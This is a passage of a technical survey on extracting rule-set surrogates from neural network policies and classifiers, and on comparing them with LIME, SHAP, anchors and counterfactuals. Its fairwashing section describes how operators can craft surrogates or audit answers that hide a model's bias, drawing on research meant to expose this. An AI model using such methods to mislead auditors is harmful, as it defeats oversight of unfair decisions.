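1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Give each recorded state a weight: the Q-value of the network's action minus the lowest Q-value of any action there.
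3. Draw a training set from all the recorded states, choosing those with higher weights more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
5. Run the tree, label the states it reaches with the network's actions and add them to the records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and keep the tree that performs best.

For example, on an empty road the braking network might assign "maintain" a value of −0.3 and "brake" a value of −0.4, which gives a weight of 0.1. With a car 10 m ahead and the gap closing fast, it might assign "brake" −1 and "maintain" −9, which gives a weight of 8. VIPER would draw the second state 80 times as often as the first.

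Bastani and colleagues also proved that label agreement can rank two policies in the wrong order. In their example, the teacher earns T points in a task of T steps. A policy that always moves left disagrees with the teacher on a shrinking share of steps as the task gets longer, but it earns nothing because it gets the few steps that matter wrong. A policy that always moves right disagrees on a substantial share of steps but finishes less than one point behind the teacher.

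VIPER's trees earned perfect scores on balancing a pole, the video game Pong and a simplified version of Pong. For Pong, the algorithm received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's tree will perform poorly if no tree approximates the teacher well.

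A perfect score does not rule out failure. Bastani and colleagues used a verification tool to search all permitted starting positions in the simplified Pong game and found one from which the tree missed the ball, a failure that ordinary test games had not revealed. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher they can keep querying and a simulator or real system in which the surrogate can act, so neither works with only recordings, such as the highway samples. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes a method for fixed recordings. It rewards the surrogate for giving each action a similar probability to the teacher's, and for choosing actions with a high advantage, meaning actions that lead to better results than the teacher's usual choice in that state. The paper's motivating example is financial trading,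 where buying or not buying makes little difference most of the time, so a simple surrogate should concentrate on matching the teacher when prices are about to move sharply. The method still needs known or estimated values for the teacher's advantages.

Another option is to add random noise to the network's actions during recording. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* does this for a pole-balancing task, so that the data include the network's recoveries from near-failures.

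### Adding regions where low returns are likely

Deproost and colleagues use the teacher's value estimates to decide where a surrogate needs more rules. Their teachers use TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow. They build their surrogate, which applies one linear formula in each Voronoi cell, in these steps:

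1. Record 100 runs of the teacher.
2. Start with a single region and fit a linear formula to all the recorded actions.
3. In each region, find the states that are more than a set distance from its centre.
4. Use the critic to estimate the value of the surrogate's action in each of these states, and keep the states with the lowest values (the lowest 60% for the lander).
5. Group those states into clusters and make the cluster centres the centres of new regions, up to a fixed limit.
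6. Assign every state to its nearest centre, refit the formulas and repeat from step 3.

Step 4 picks states where the surrogate's action has a low value, without comparing that value with the teacher's, so it does not quite find the states where the surrogate does badly. Suppose the lander is falling fast near the ground, where the teacher's action is worth −50 and the surrogate's −51. In a second state, the teacher's action is worth 200 and the surrogate's only 120. The algorithm picks the first state before the second, although the surrogate loses 1 point in the first and 80 in the second. VIPER's weights avoid this problem by subtracting one value from another within the same state.

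Deproost and colleagues ran the finished surrogates in closed loop and compared them with a version that places new regions at random. The table gives average returns over 20 runs, with the average number of regions in brackets.

| Task | Network | Regions guided by the critic | Regions placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a square | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Car in a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
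| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The lander's surrogate lost 7 points, or 4% of the network's return. This could be chance, because results varied by about 25 points from run to run. The walker's surrogate lost 28%, which is far too much to be chance. It is also hard to read. Each of its 117 regions has a centre with 24 coordinates and four linear formulas with 25 numbers each, for a total of about 14,500 numbers.

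Using the critic to guide where regions are placed clearly helped on the walker, where it scored higher than random placement while using a third as many regions. On the lander, random placement scored slightly higher but used almost three times as many regions. Deproost and colleagues did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of regions, so the lander results do not show which one places regions better.

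### Why one lander needed 56 regions and another four rules

Araballi and colleagues approximated a lunar-lander network with four fuzzy rules. The numbers 4 and 56 are not directly comparable because they measure different things, even though the rules in both studies use linear formulas.

Araballi and colleagues measured how closely the rules matched recorded actions, but they report no closed-loop result for the four-rule version. Closed-loop tests matter because Garrido-Merchán's rules kept crashing the lander even as their agreement on recorded states rose. Deproost and colleagues measured the surrogate's return when it flew the lander itself.

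The 56 regions are also not a minimum. Step 4 always selects the same proportion of states, no matter how good the surrogate's actions already are, so the algorithm keeps adding regions until the distance limit or another cap stops it. When Deproost and colleagues doubled the distance limit on the square-crossing task, the number of regions fell from nine to three. They chose their settings by hand and did not look for the smallest number of regions needed to land safely.

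Each study also trained its own teacher network, and one network may behave almost linearly where another does not. Fuzzy rules blend into each other, whereas a Voronoi surrogate switches abruptly between formulas and may need more regions to follow a smooth change. A 2022 neuro-fuzzy system matched another lander agent's performance with four rules, so a small set can be enough for some teachers. Running both surrogates in closed loop on the same teacher would show how much each factor contributes.

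### Pruning by return

Another way to find a small rule set is to start with a large one and remove parts while checking its performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten control tasks. Their best pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node and removes a batch of the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return stays above a set limit. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, so that one essential node does not block the removal of the rest.

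The return check protects essential nodes that the tree rarely uses, such as those for an emergency, but only if the test runs include that emergency.

The network scored about 262 points on a lander with continuous thrust. The next table shows some of the pruned trees, with each average return followed by its spread.

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
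| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. With spreads this wide, some of these differences are probably luck. Choosing the best tree from many noisy results also tends to overstate how good it is, so the chosen tree needs new test runs.

Pruning by return can also make the rules behave less like the network. On a lander with on-off engines, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 points before pruning, while its teacher scored 149. They suggest that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. Like NeuroRule's more accurate rules, the tree is therefore a better replacement for the network than an explanation of it. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules with slanted conditions to agents with continuous actions, also reports that rules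 can match or improve on the original policy.

Garrido-Merchán explicitly aimed for such improvement. In a small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Garrido-Merchán extracted rules from a network that had not finished training, then edited them, keeping only edits that raised the return. The edited rules reached the goal every time and achieved a higher return than the network in all 15 repetitions, but they matched the network's action in only about 71% of the states the network visited. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful copy.

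The grid world has only 16,944 reachable states, so Garrido-Merchán could also calculate exactly how much each disagreement changes the return. In the runs with fully trained networks, the rules disagreed with the network about 5% of the time. A worst-case formula based only on this rate allows the two returns to differ by about 990 points, although the best possible return is 0.81. Weighting each disagreement by its effect on the return gives a limit of 0.073, which equals the true difference between the rules' return and the network's lower one.

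A rule set can achieve a good return even if it behaves badly or differs from the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the tree for the balanced pole kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushes, which would wear out a real motor. Fifty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The paper reports that the pole swung between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but by its own definition a run fails beyond 0.21 radians. At least one of those figures must be wrong, so the paper does not establish how close the pole came to falling.

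## Does a close match show how the network decides?

High fidelity means that the rules predict the network's outputs on the inputs tested. Even when fidelity is perfect, the network may use different inputs from the rules or work through different steps, though readers often infer that both are the same. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports an experiment in which law students read rules that matched a bail model 98% of the time but left out race and gender, which the model used. Most of them said they would trust the model, compared with almost none of those who saw the model itself.

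### Same outputs, different inputs

Suppose a car measures closing speed with both a radar and a camera. Its network brakes when the radar reading exceeds 5 m/s and ignores the camera. A researcher fits a surrogate to recorded drives and gets:

IF the camera's closing speed is above 5 m/s THEN brake, OTHERWISE maintain speed.

| Radar | Camera | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 8 m/s | brakes | brakes |
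| 2 m/s | 2 m/s | maintains | maintains |
| 8 m/s | 2 m/s | brakes | maintains |
| 2 m/s | 8 m/s | maintains | brakes |

In ordinary driving the two sensors agree, so only the first two rows occur and fidelity is 100%. Mud on the camera lens would expose the mistake, but more ordinary driving would not. If the researcher draws each reading independently and uniformly from 0 to 10 m/s, the rule and the network agree only half the time.

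Lakkaraju and Bastani use the same construction, with two identical inputs, to prove that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. The inputs don't have to be identical for the problem to arise. If the two readings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the threshold is at the average reading, the rule's fidelity is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

When a rule uses the wrong input, a correlation of 0.99 with the right one gives 95.5% agreement with the network, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 85.6%. A rule can therefore match the network more than 90% of the time even if it is built entirely on the wrong input. The seven inputs in Soares and colleagues' highway rules came from a ranking that took little account of the network's output, so 98.94% agreement does not show that the network ignored the other thirteen inputs.

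Rules can also use the same inputs as the network but calculate the answer differently. The braking network from the earlier sections brakes when v exceeds 0.2d. It might calculate a safe speed of 0.2d and compare v with it, or it might divide d by v and check whether the result is under five seconds. Both calculations give the same output for any car that is getting closer, so comparing outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

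### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong wherever the two disagree. At 90% fidelity, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who doesn't know which ones cannot rely on any of them, or on the model they describe.

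Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

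The first argument needs some qualification. Exact surrogates exist, such as decision trees equivalent to ReLU networks, although they are usually too large to read. Anyone who can run the network can also check whether it agrees with the surrogate on a particular case, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. That check doesn't address the second objection, because in the sensor example the outputs agree in every ordinary case.

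For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models that people can read from the start. She argues that on data with meaningful features, these often predict as well as opaque ones. For example, three rules about age and past crimes match the accuracy of COMPAS. Like Vidal and Ferry, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) appeals to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well. It contrasts choosing freely among these models with building a surrogate, which has to imitate one particular model.

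Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give an idea of how much predictive performance is lost by using a readable model instead of an opaque one. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across real tabular data sets, four kinds of opaque model averaged 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per input reached 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which such a sum cannot express. Rules can express some of them, since AND makes the effect of one condition depend on another. The comparison provides little evidence about tasks such as driving or vision.

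### Where an imperfect surrogate is enough

People who need to understand a model cannot always replace it with a simpler one. ProPublica could not replace COMPAS with three rules, and an engineer investigating a crash needs to know about the network that was driving.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations made after training only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and colleagues rely on them anyway. A surrogate can offer functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output will change when the inputs do. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at this, and another in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage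 points more accurately with highlighted images than with the opaque system alone. Neither experiment involved rule sets. They also cite studies in which explanations made people defer to the system more, or made the person and system perform worse together.

How close the match has to be depends on the use. A nurse who wants to anticipate which patients a system will flag can work with rules that are right 95% of the time, because she will soon see the system's own answer and can correct the rest. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) also treats the required fit as a pragmatic question, but adds that users must know where the surrogate is reliable and where it fails.

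Even 97% agreement is too low for some purposes. Suppose a bank's model approves 30% of men and 17% of women, and a third of applicants are women. A surrogate copies every decision about men but approves a further 7.2% of women. It disagrees with the model on only 2.4% of all applicants, but it reduces the gap between the groups from 13 points to 5.8. Anyone who judged the bank by the surrogate would miss more than half of the gap.

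### Fairwashing

A company could look for such a surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, to show that it works. LaundryML searches for lists of crisp rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity. Unfairness is the gap between how often two groups get the favourable prediction. Raising β favours fairer-looking rules, and raising λ favours shorter lists.

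The teachers were random forests, one predicting high incomes from US census records and the other predicting reoffending from ProPublica's data. For each forest, Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. They kept the lists with at most half the forest's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| Data | Forest's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
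| Census income, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the census data, an auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the forest and the least important to the rules. LaundryML also produced local explanations for women whom the forest had rejected. At the highest β, it found, for every woman tested, an explanation that gave the same rejection but showed no gap among similar people.

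The reoffending result is less alarming, because an auditor should question rules that disagree with the model on a quarter of people. A rule list that gives everyone the more common answer would show no gap, but could have high fidelity if that answer is common enough.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on four data sets, with teachers that included neural networks. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the teacher's unfairness kept fidelity above 92% on census income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. The credit result is weak evidence because the teachers' unfairness gaps there were at most four points.

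Doctored surrogates had mostly similar fidelity and unfairness on a separate test group, so an auditor would be unlikely to expose one by testing it on people it was not fitted to. A surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network also matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95% of people, so a company could reuse its explanation after updating the model.

Another possible check is to compare fidelity between groups. In the bank example, the surrogate agrees with the model on all the men but only 92.8% of the women, which looks suspicious. The bank could avoid this by using a surrogate that approves an extra 3.6% of women and rejects an extra 3.6% of men. Fidelity is then 96.4% in both groups, and the approval gap is still 5.8 points. An auditor would have to look at the direction of the errors, which always favour women and disfavour men. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking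 in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some difference between groups is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate, and that detection methods cannot rule out fairwashing in general.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness can vary among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. They found a wider range on the census data, which was also easier to fairwash, than on the reoffending data.

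The most direct check is to calculate the gap from the model's own decisions instead of a surrogate's, but this requires access to the real decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that a platform could answer an auditor's queries with a fair model while using an unfair one for customers. They propose comparing the answers with an independent source of data, which can be useful even if it doesn't match the platform's answers perfectly.

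A surrogate can even include the damaging condition and still hide it. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, show that when a system rejects every member of one group, its operator can push the question about group membership as far down the surrogate decision tree as they like. People reading a decision tree tend to assume that the most important questions come first, so they may underestimate this one.

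### What law students trusted

Fairwashing research shows that misleading rules exist. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such rules mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous time in jail and failures to appear in court topped the list of facts to include.

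Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two preferred inputs. The model was a set of rules, so they could show it to some participants and find out whether people trusted it when they knew how it worked. They also fitted three surrogates to its predictions. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

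| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly differs between the surrogates, but trust ranges from 10% to 88%. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules, so they were treating the rules' inputs as the model's inputs.

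Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested a defence by letting six more participants ask for different views of the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This defence depends on the reader thinking to ask about the right input and on the software giving accurate answers.

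### A faithful copy that predicts badly

*Faithful to What?* showed that fidelity is also separate from accuracy. Its linear surrogate for medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. The table gives each model's R² against the actual costs.

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

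Apart from chance, the surrogate could not have done better than the plain linear model, because least-squares fitting to the costs already finds the linear model that predicts them best. However, the shortfall is oddly large. If all three models were scored on the same large population, the surrogate's error (0.33) would equal the plain linear model's error (0.22) plus the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. That part would be 0.11 out of the network's total error of 0.13, so a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should not have so much error that a linear formula could correct. The network may have been poorly scaled, or the scores may come from samples too small or too different to compare.

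A second test used California house prices, with the network trained only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as its R² against the network, was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of districts. However, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the richest tenth.

These results show that fidelity does not measure knowledge of the task, but they do not show that the surrogates misdescribe their networks, since an R² of 0.92 is a fairly close match.

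Scientists sometimes want to use an explanation of a model to learn facts about the world, such as which genes cause a disease. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not establish such facts. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither examines the mechanism that produced the outcomes. The rules can suggest a hypothesis, but that hypothesis needs outside evidence, such as an experiment on the genes.

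### Changing inputs separately

A researcher can find out whether a network uses the radar or the camera by changing one reading and keeping the other fixed. In the example, one query with the radar at 8 m/s and the camera at 2 m/s is enough.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrate the problem using image networks. Their pictures contain three handwritten digits, and the ink colour varies with the size of the number. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour differed from the shape labels equally often. They also prove that more data of the original kind cannot show which feature a model uses if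 that data never contains the combinations of features that would distinguish the possibilities.

Their method starts with a set of candidate explanations of the network. It finds an edit on which the candidates disagree, runs the network on the edited picture and discards the candidates that predicted its output incorrectly. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted edit, which took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. If the original set included a correct explanation, the remaining candidates also agree with the network on every permitted edit. Otherwise, this guarantee can fail without warning. In cases where a network bypassed a component that all the candidates relied on, testing 20 extra random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

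Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that can substitute for each other. Suppose the network brakes when either the radar or the camera reads above 5 m/s, and both read 8 m/s. If the researcher lowers only one reading, the network still brakes, so it appears to use neither sensor. The researcher also has to lower both readings together.

Separate changes can also produce impossible inputs, as in Burger's experiments. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) therefore test explanations only on real data. Their method, AXE, measures how well the inputs that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's outputs on their own, using the most similar examples in the data. It detected every case of an attack in which a discriminatory model gives unbiased outputs on unrealistic inputs to fool LIME and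 SHAP. But AXE could not distinguish between two perfectly correlated sensors, because on real data each predicts the network's output equally well.

### Swapping values inside the network

A claim about the steps a network follows needs a test inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes one such test, the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network follows the proposed steps.

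Suppose the braking network is run twice, first with a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, then with a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s. It maintains speed in both runs. If the network calculates a safe speed, that speed is 8 m/s in the first run and 2 m/s in the second. Copying the 2 m/s into the first run should make the network brake, since the closing speed of 6 m/s is higher. If the network instead calculates the time until the gap closes, that time is 6.7 seconds in the first run and 10 seconds in the second. Copying the 10 seconds into the first run should leave the decision unchanged.

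*Causal Abstraction* (2023) scores a proposed set of steps by how often the steps predict the network's output after such a swap. When both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score only measures how often the outputs agree. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a related test to rules, which must still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rules name.

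It is hard to find where a network stores a value, because the value may be spread over many units. Researchers usually train a mapping to locate it, but a flexible mapping can find values that the network doesn't store. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that every network can be matched to every algorithm if any nonlinear mapping is allowed. They show that even linear mappings can mislead.

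Their thought experiment concerns a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose the model stores −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the extra unit stores −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". A mapping could treat the sum of the two values as one variable and the difference (number minus gender) as another. For "man", the sum is −4 and the difference is 2, while the sum for "woman" is 2. Copying that sum into the run for "man" gives a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, so the number value becomes (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and the model switches to "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses it.

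Sutter and colleagues found false features of this kind in trained language models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a correct account of the steps must pass the swap test, but that passing does not prove an account correct.

An account that fails an internal test can still be useful for prediction. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied networks that process nested brackets. Networks with a certain pattern in their attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each position draws on the others, tended to follow a nesting rule on unfamiliar inputs. Yet blocking the pattern sometimes made the networks follow the rule more closely, so the pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it.

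## How do rule sets compare with LIME, SHAP and other explanations?

A global rule set describes a network's behaviour over many inputs, while the most widely used alternatives explain one output at a time. LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency give each input feature a score. Anchors and LORE produce a rule that holds near one input, and a counterfactual is a changed input that would change the output. These methods can rank the features differently for the same decision, even when each describes the network correctly.

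The toy braking network shows how this happens. Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. The network's score, v − 0.2d, is 5 − 4 = 1, which is above zero, so the network brakes.

### Gradients and LIME

Gradient saliency uses the slope of the network's output with respect to each input, ∂f/∂x. The braking score has a slope of −0.2 for the gap and 1 for the closing speed, so another metre of gap lowers the score by 0.2 and another metre per second of closing speed raises it by 1. Computing the slopes takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards, but requires access to the weights. The result also depends on which output the researcher chooses, because the decision, unlike the score, is flat on both sides of the boundary. Its slope at 20 m and 5 m/s is zero for both inputs, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

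LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a search for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over random variations z of the input, and f(z) is the network's output for each one. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g, which in practice is usually a linear model with a limited number of inputs.

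The braking score is linear, so LIME finds the weights −0.2 and 1 exactly, whatever the width. On a curved function, LIME would give a kind of average slope over the neighbourhood, while the gradient would give the slope at a single point.

LIME represents a text by which words are present and an image by which patches are present. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could see from this that the classifier would probably fail on other text. Patches cannot explain some image models, such as one that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

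### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the current output with the network's average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. An input's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders:

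φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [E(S and i) − E(S)].

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. E(S) is the average output when only the values of the inputs in S are known.

Suppose the average gap is 40 m and the average closing speed is 4 m/s, which gives an average score of 4 − 8 = −4. Revealing the 20 m gap raises the expected score to 0, and revealing the speed of 5 m/s raises it to 1. SHAP therefore gives the gap 4 and the speed 1. The order in which the inputs are revealed makes no difference because the score is linear. Each value is the input's weight times its difference from its average. Lundberg and Lee's printed formula for linear models adds these values to the model's constant term instead of its average output. The constant is 0 here, so the total would be 5 instead of the actual score of 1.

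SHAP values also depend on which output they explain. Suppose we explain the decision instead of the score, with 40 m and 4 m/s as the only reference case. Changing just the gap brings the score to 0, and changing just the speed brings it to −3, so the network brakes only when both change. Each input therefore gets half the credit.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this holds only once E(S), which it calls the value function, is fixed, and that changing E(S) changes the attributions.

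Suppose a network takes the two speed sensors from the previous section as inputs, outputs the radar reading and ignores the camera. Both sensors always agree, and both now read 8 m/s against an average of 4 m/s. Lundberg and Lee define E(S) using what the known inputs reveal about the others. The camera reading therefore reveals the radar reading, and each sensor gets a SHAP value of 2. Their usual approximation treats the inputs as independent, which gives the radar 4 and the camera 0.

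Computing exact SHAP values for M inputs requires 2ᴹ combinations of inputs, which is 128 for seven inputs and about 134 million for the 27 inputs of Ford's highway network. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from fewer combinations, using a regression like LIME's but with different weights. With seven inputs, a combination with one or six known inputs counts ten times as much as one with three or four.

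Related methods use a fixed reference instead of an average. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network's layers, and Lundberg and Lee describe layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with every reference set to zero. With references of zero, the braking score splits into −4 for the 20 m gap and 5 for the speed, so the gap counts against braking. With a reference gap of 40 m, the same 20 m gap counts towards braking.

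### Local rules and counterfactuals

Anchors searches for conditions that almost guarantee the model will give the same output as it did for the original input. *Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* rates each such rule by its coverage (the share of examples that meet its conditions) and its precision (the share of those examples for which it gives the right output).

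For the braking decision, a local rule is

IF the gap is at most 20 m AND the closing speed is at least 5 m/s THEN brake.

The rule's precision is 100%, because the score is at least 1 wherever the rule applies. If inputs are spread evenly over gaps up to 50 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, its coverage is 20%. A user who accepts 80% precision could drop the speed condition, since the network brakes in 80% of cases with a gap of at most 20 m. That doubles the coverage but makes speed seem irrelevant.

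LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs around the original one and fits a decision tree to the network's outputs. The original input's path through the tree becomes the rule. Paths to a different output become contrasting rules, such as "above 25 m, maintain speed" when the closing speed is near 5 m/s.

Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that would alter the output. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the standard formula, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017:

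minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and y′ is the desired output. A large λ forces the output towards y′, and the distance term keeps the change small.

At a speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 20 m, the braking network brakes. It would stop braking if the gap grew to 25 m or the speed fell to 4 m/s. The change in speed is smaller if a metre and a metre per second count equally, but both changes are 0.1 if the inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With that rescaling, the smallest change by straight-line distance alters both inputs, to 22.5 m and 4.5 m/s. Users of REASONX can rule out impractical changes, for example by requiring the speed to stay the same.

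### Why the answers differ

| Method | Gap (20 m) | Closing speed (5 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LIME | −0.2 per metre | +1 per m/s |
| SHAP, from the average | +4 | +1 |
| Contributions from zero | −4 | +5 |
| Local rule | at most 20 m | at least 5 m/s |
| Counterfactual | stops braking at 25 m | stops braking at 4 m/s |

Speed ranks first in the gradient and LIME because changing the speed by 1 m/s affects the score more than changing the gap by 1 m. This ranking depends on the units. If the gap were measured in tens of metres, its weight would be −2 and it would rank first. The gap ranks first in SHAP because it is 20 m below average, while the speed is only 1 m/s above. In traffic with an average gap of 20 m, the gap's SHAP value would be zero, even though the network would be the same. The local rule and the counterfactual give limits instead of a ranking. All five rows are correct,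 so an engineer has to know what each method computes before comparing their outputs.

The global rule sets from earlier sections do less well on this case. The two fuzzy rules output "brake", with firing strengths of 0.30 for "brake" and 0.20 for "maintain speed". The staircase of four crisp rules outputs "maintain speed" because the gap is not below 20 m, so it cannot explain why the network braked. Local methods avoid this problem by starting from the network's own output.

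| Method | Scope | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Stability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global rule set | All inputs of interest | What does the network usually do? | Outputs, sometimes hidden units | High once, then very low per case | Fixed until someone refits it | Wrong about some individual cases |
| Gradient saliency | One input | Which tiny change has the most effect? | Weights | One pass each way | Repeatable, but can differ sharply between neighbouring inputs | Near zero where the output is flat |
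| LIME | Surroundings of one input | Which linear model fits nearby? | Outputs | Often thousands of queries per case | Varies with the samples and width | Curved boundaries and unrealistic variations |
| SHAP | One input against a reference | What moved the output from the average? | Outputs and reference data | Up to 2ᴹ combinations per case | Repeatable if exact, but changes with the reference | Credit for unused inputs that correlate with used ones |
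| Anchors and LORE | Region around one input | When does the output stay the same? | Outputs | Many queries per case | Can vary with the samples | Very narrow rules |
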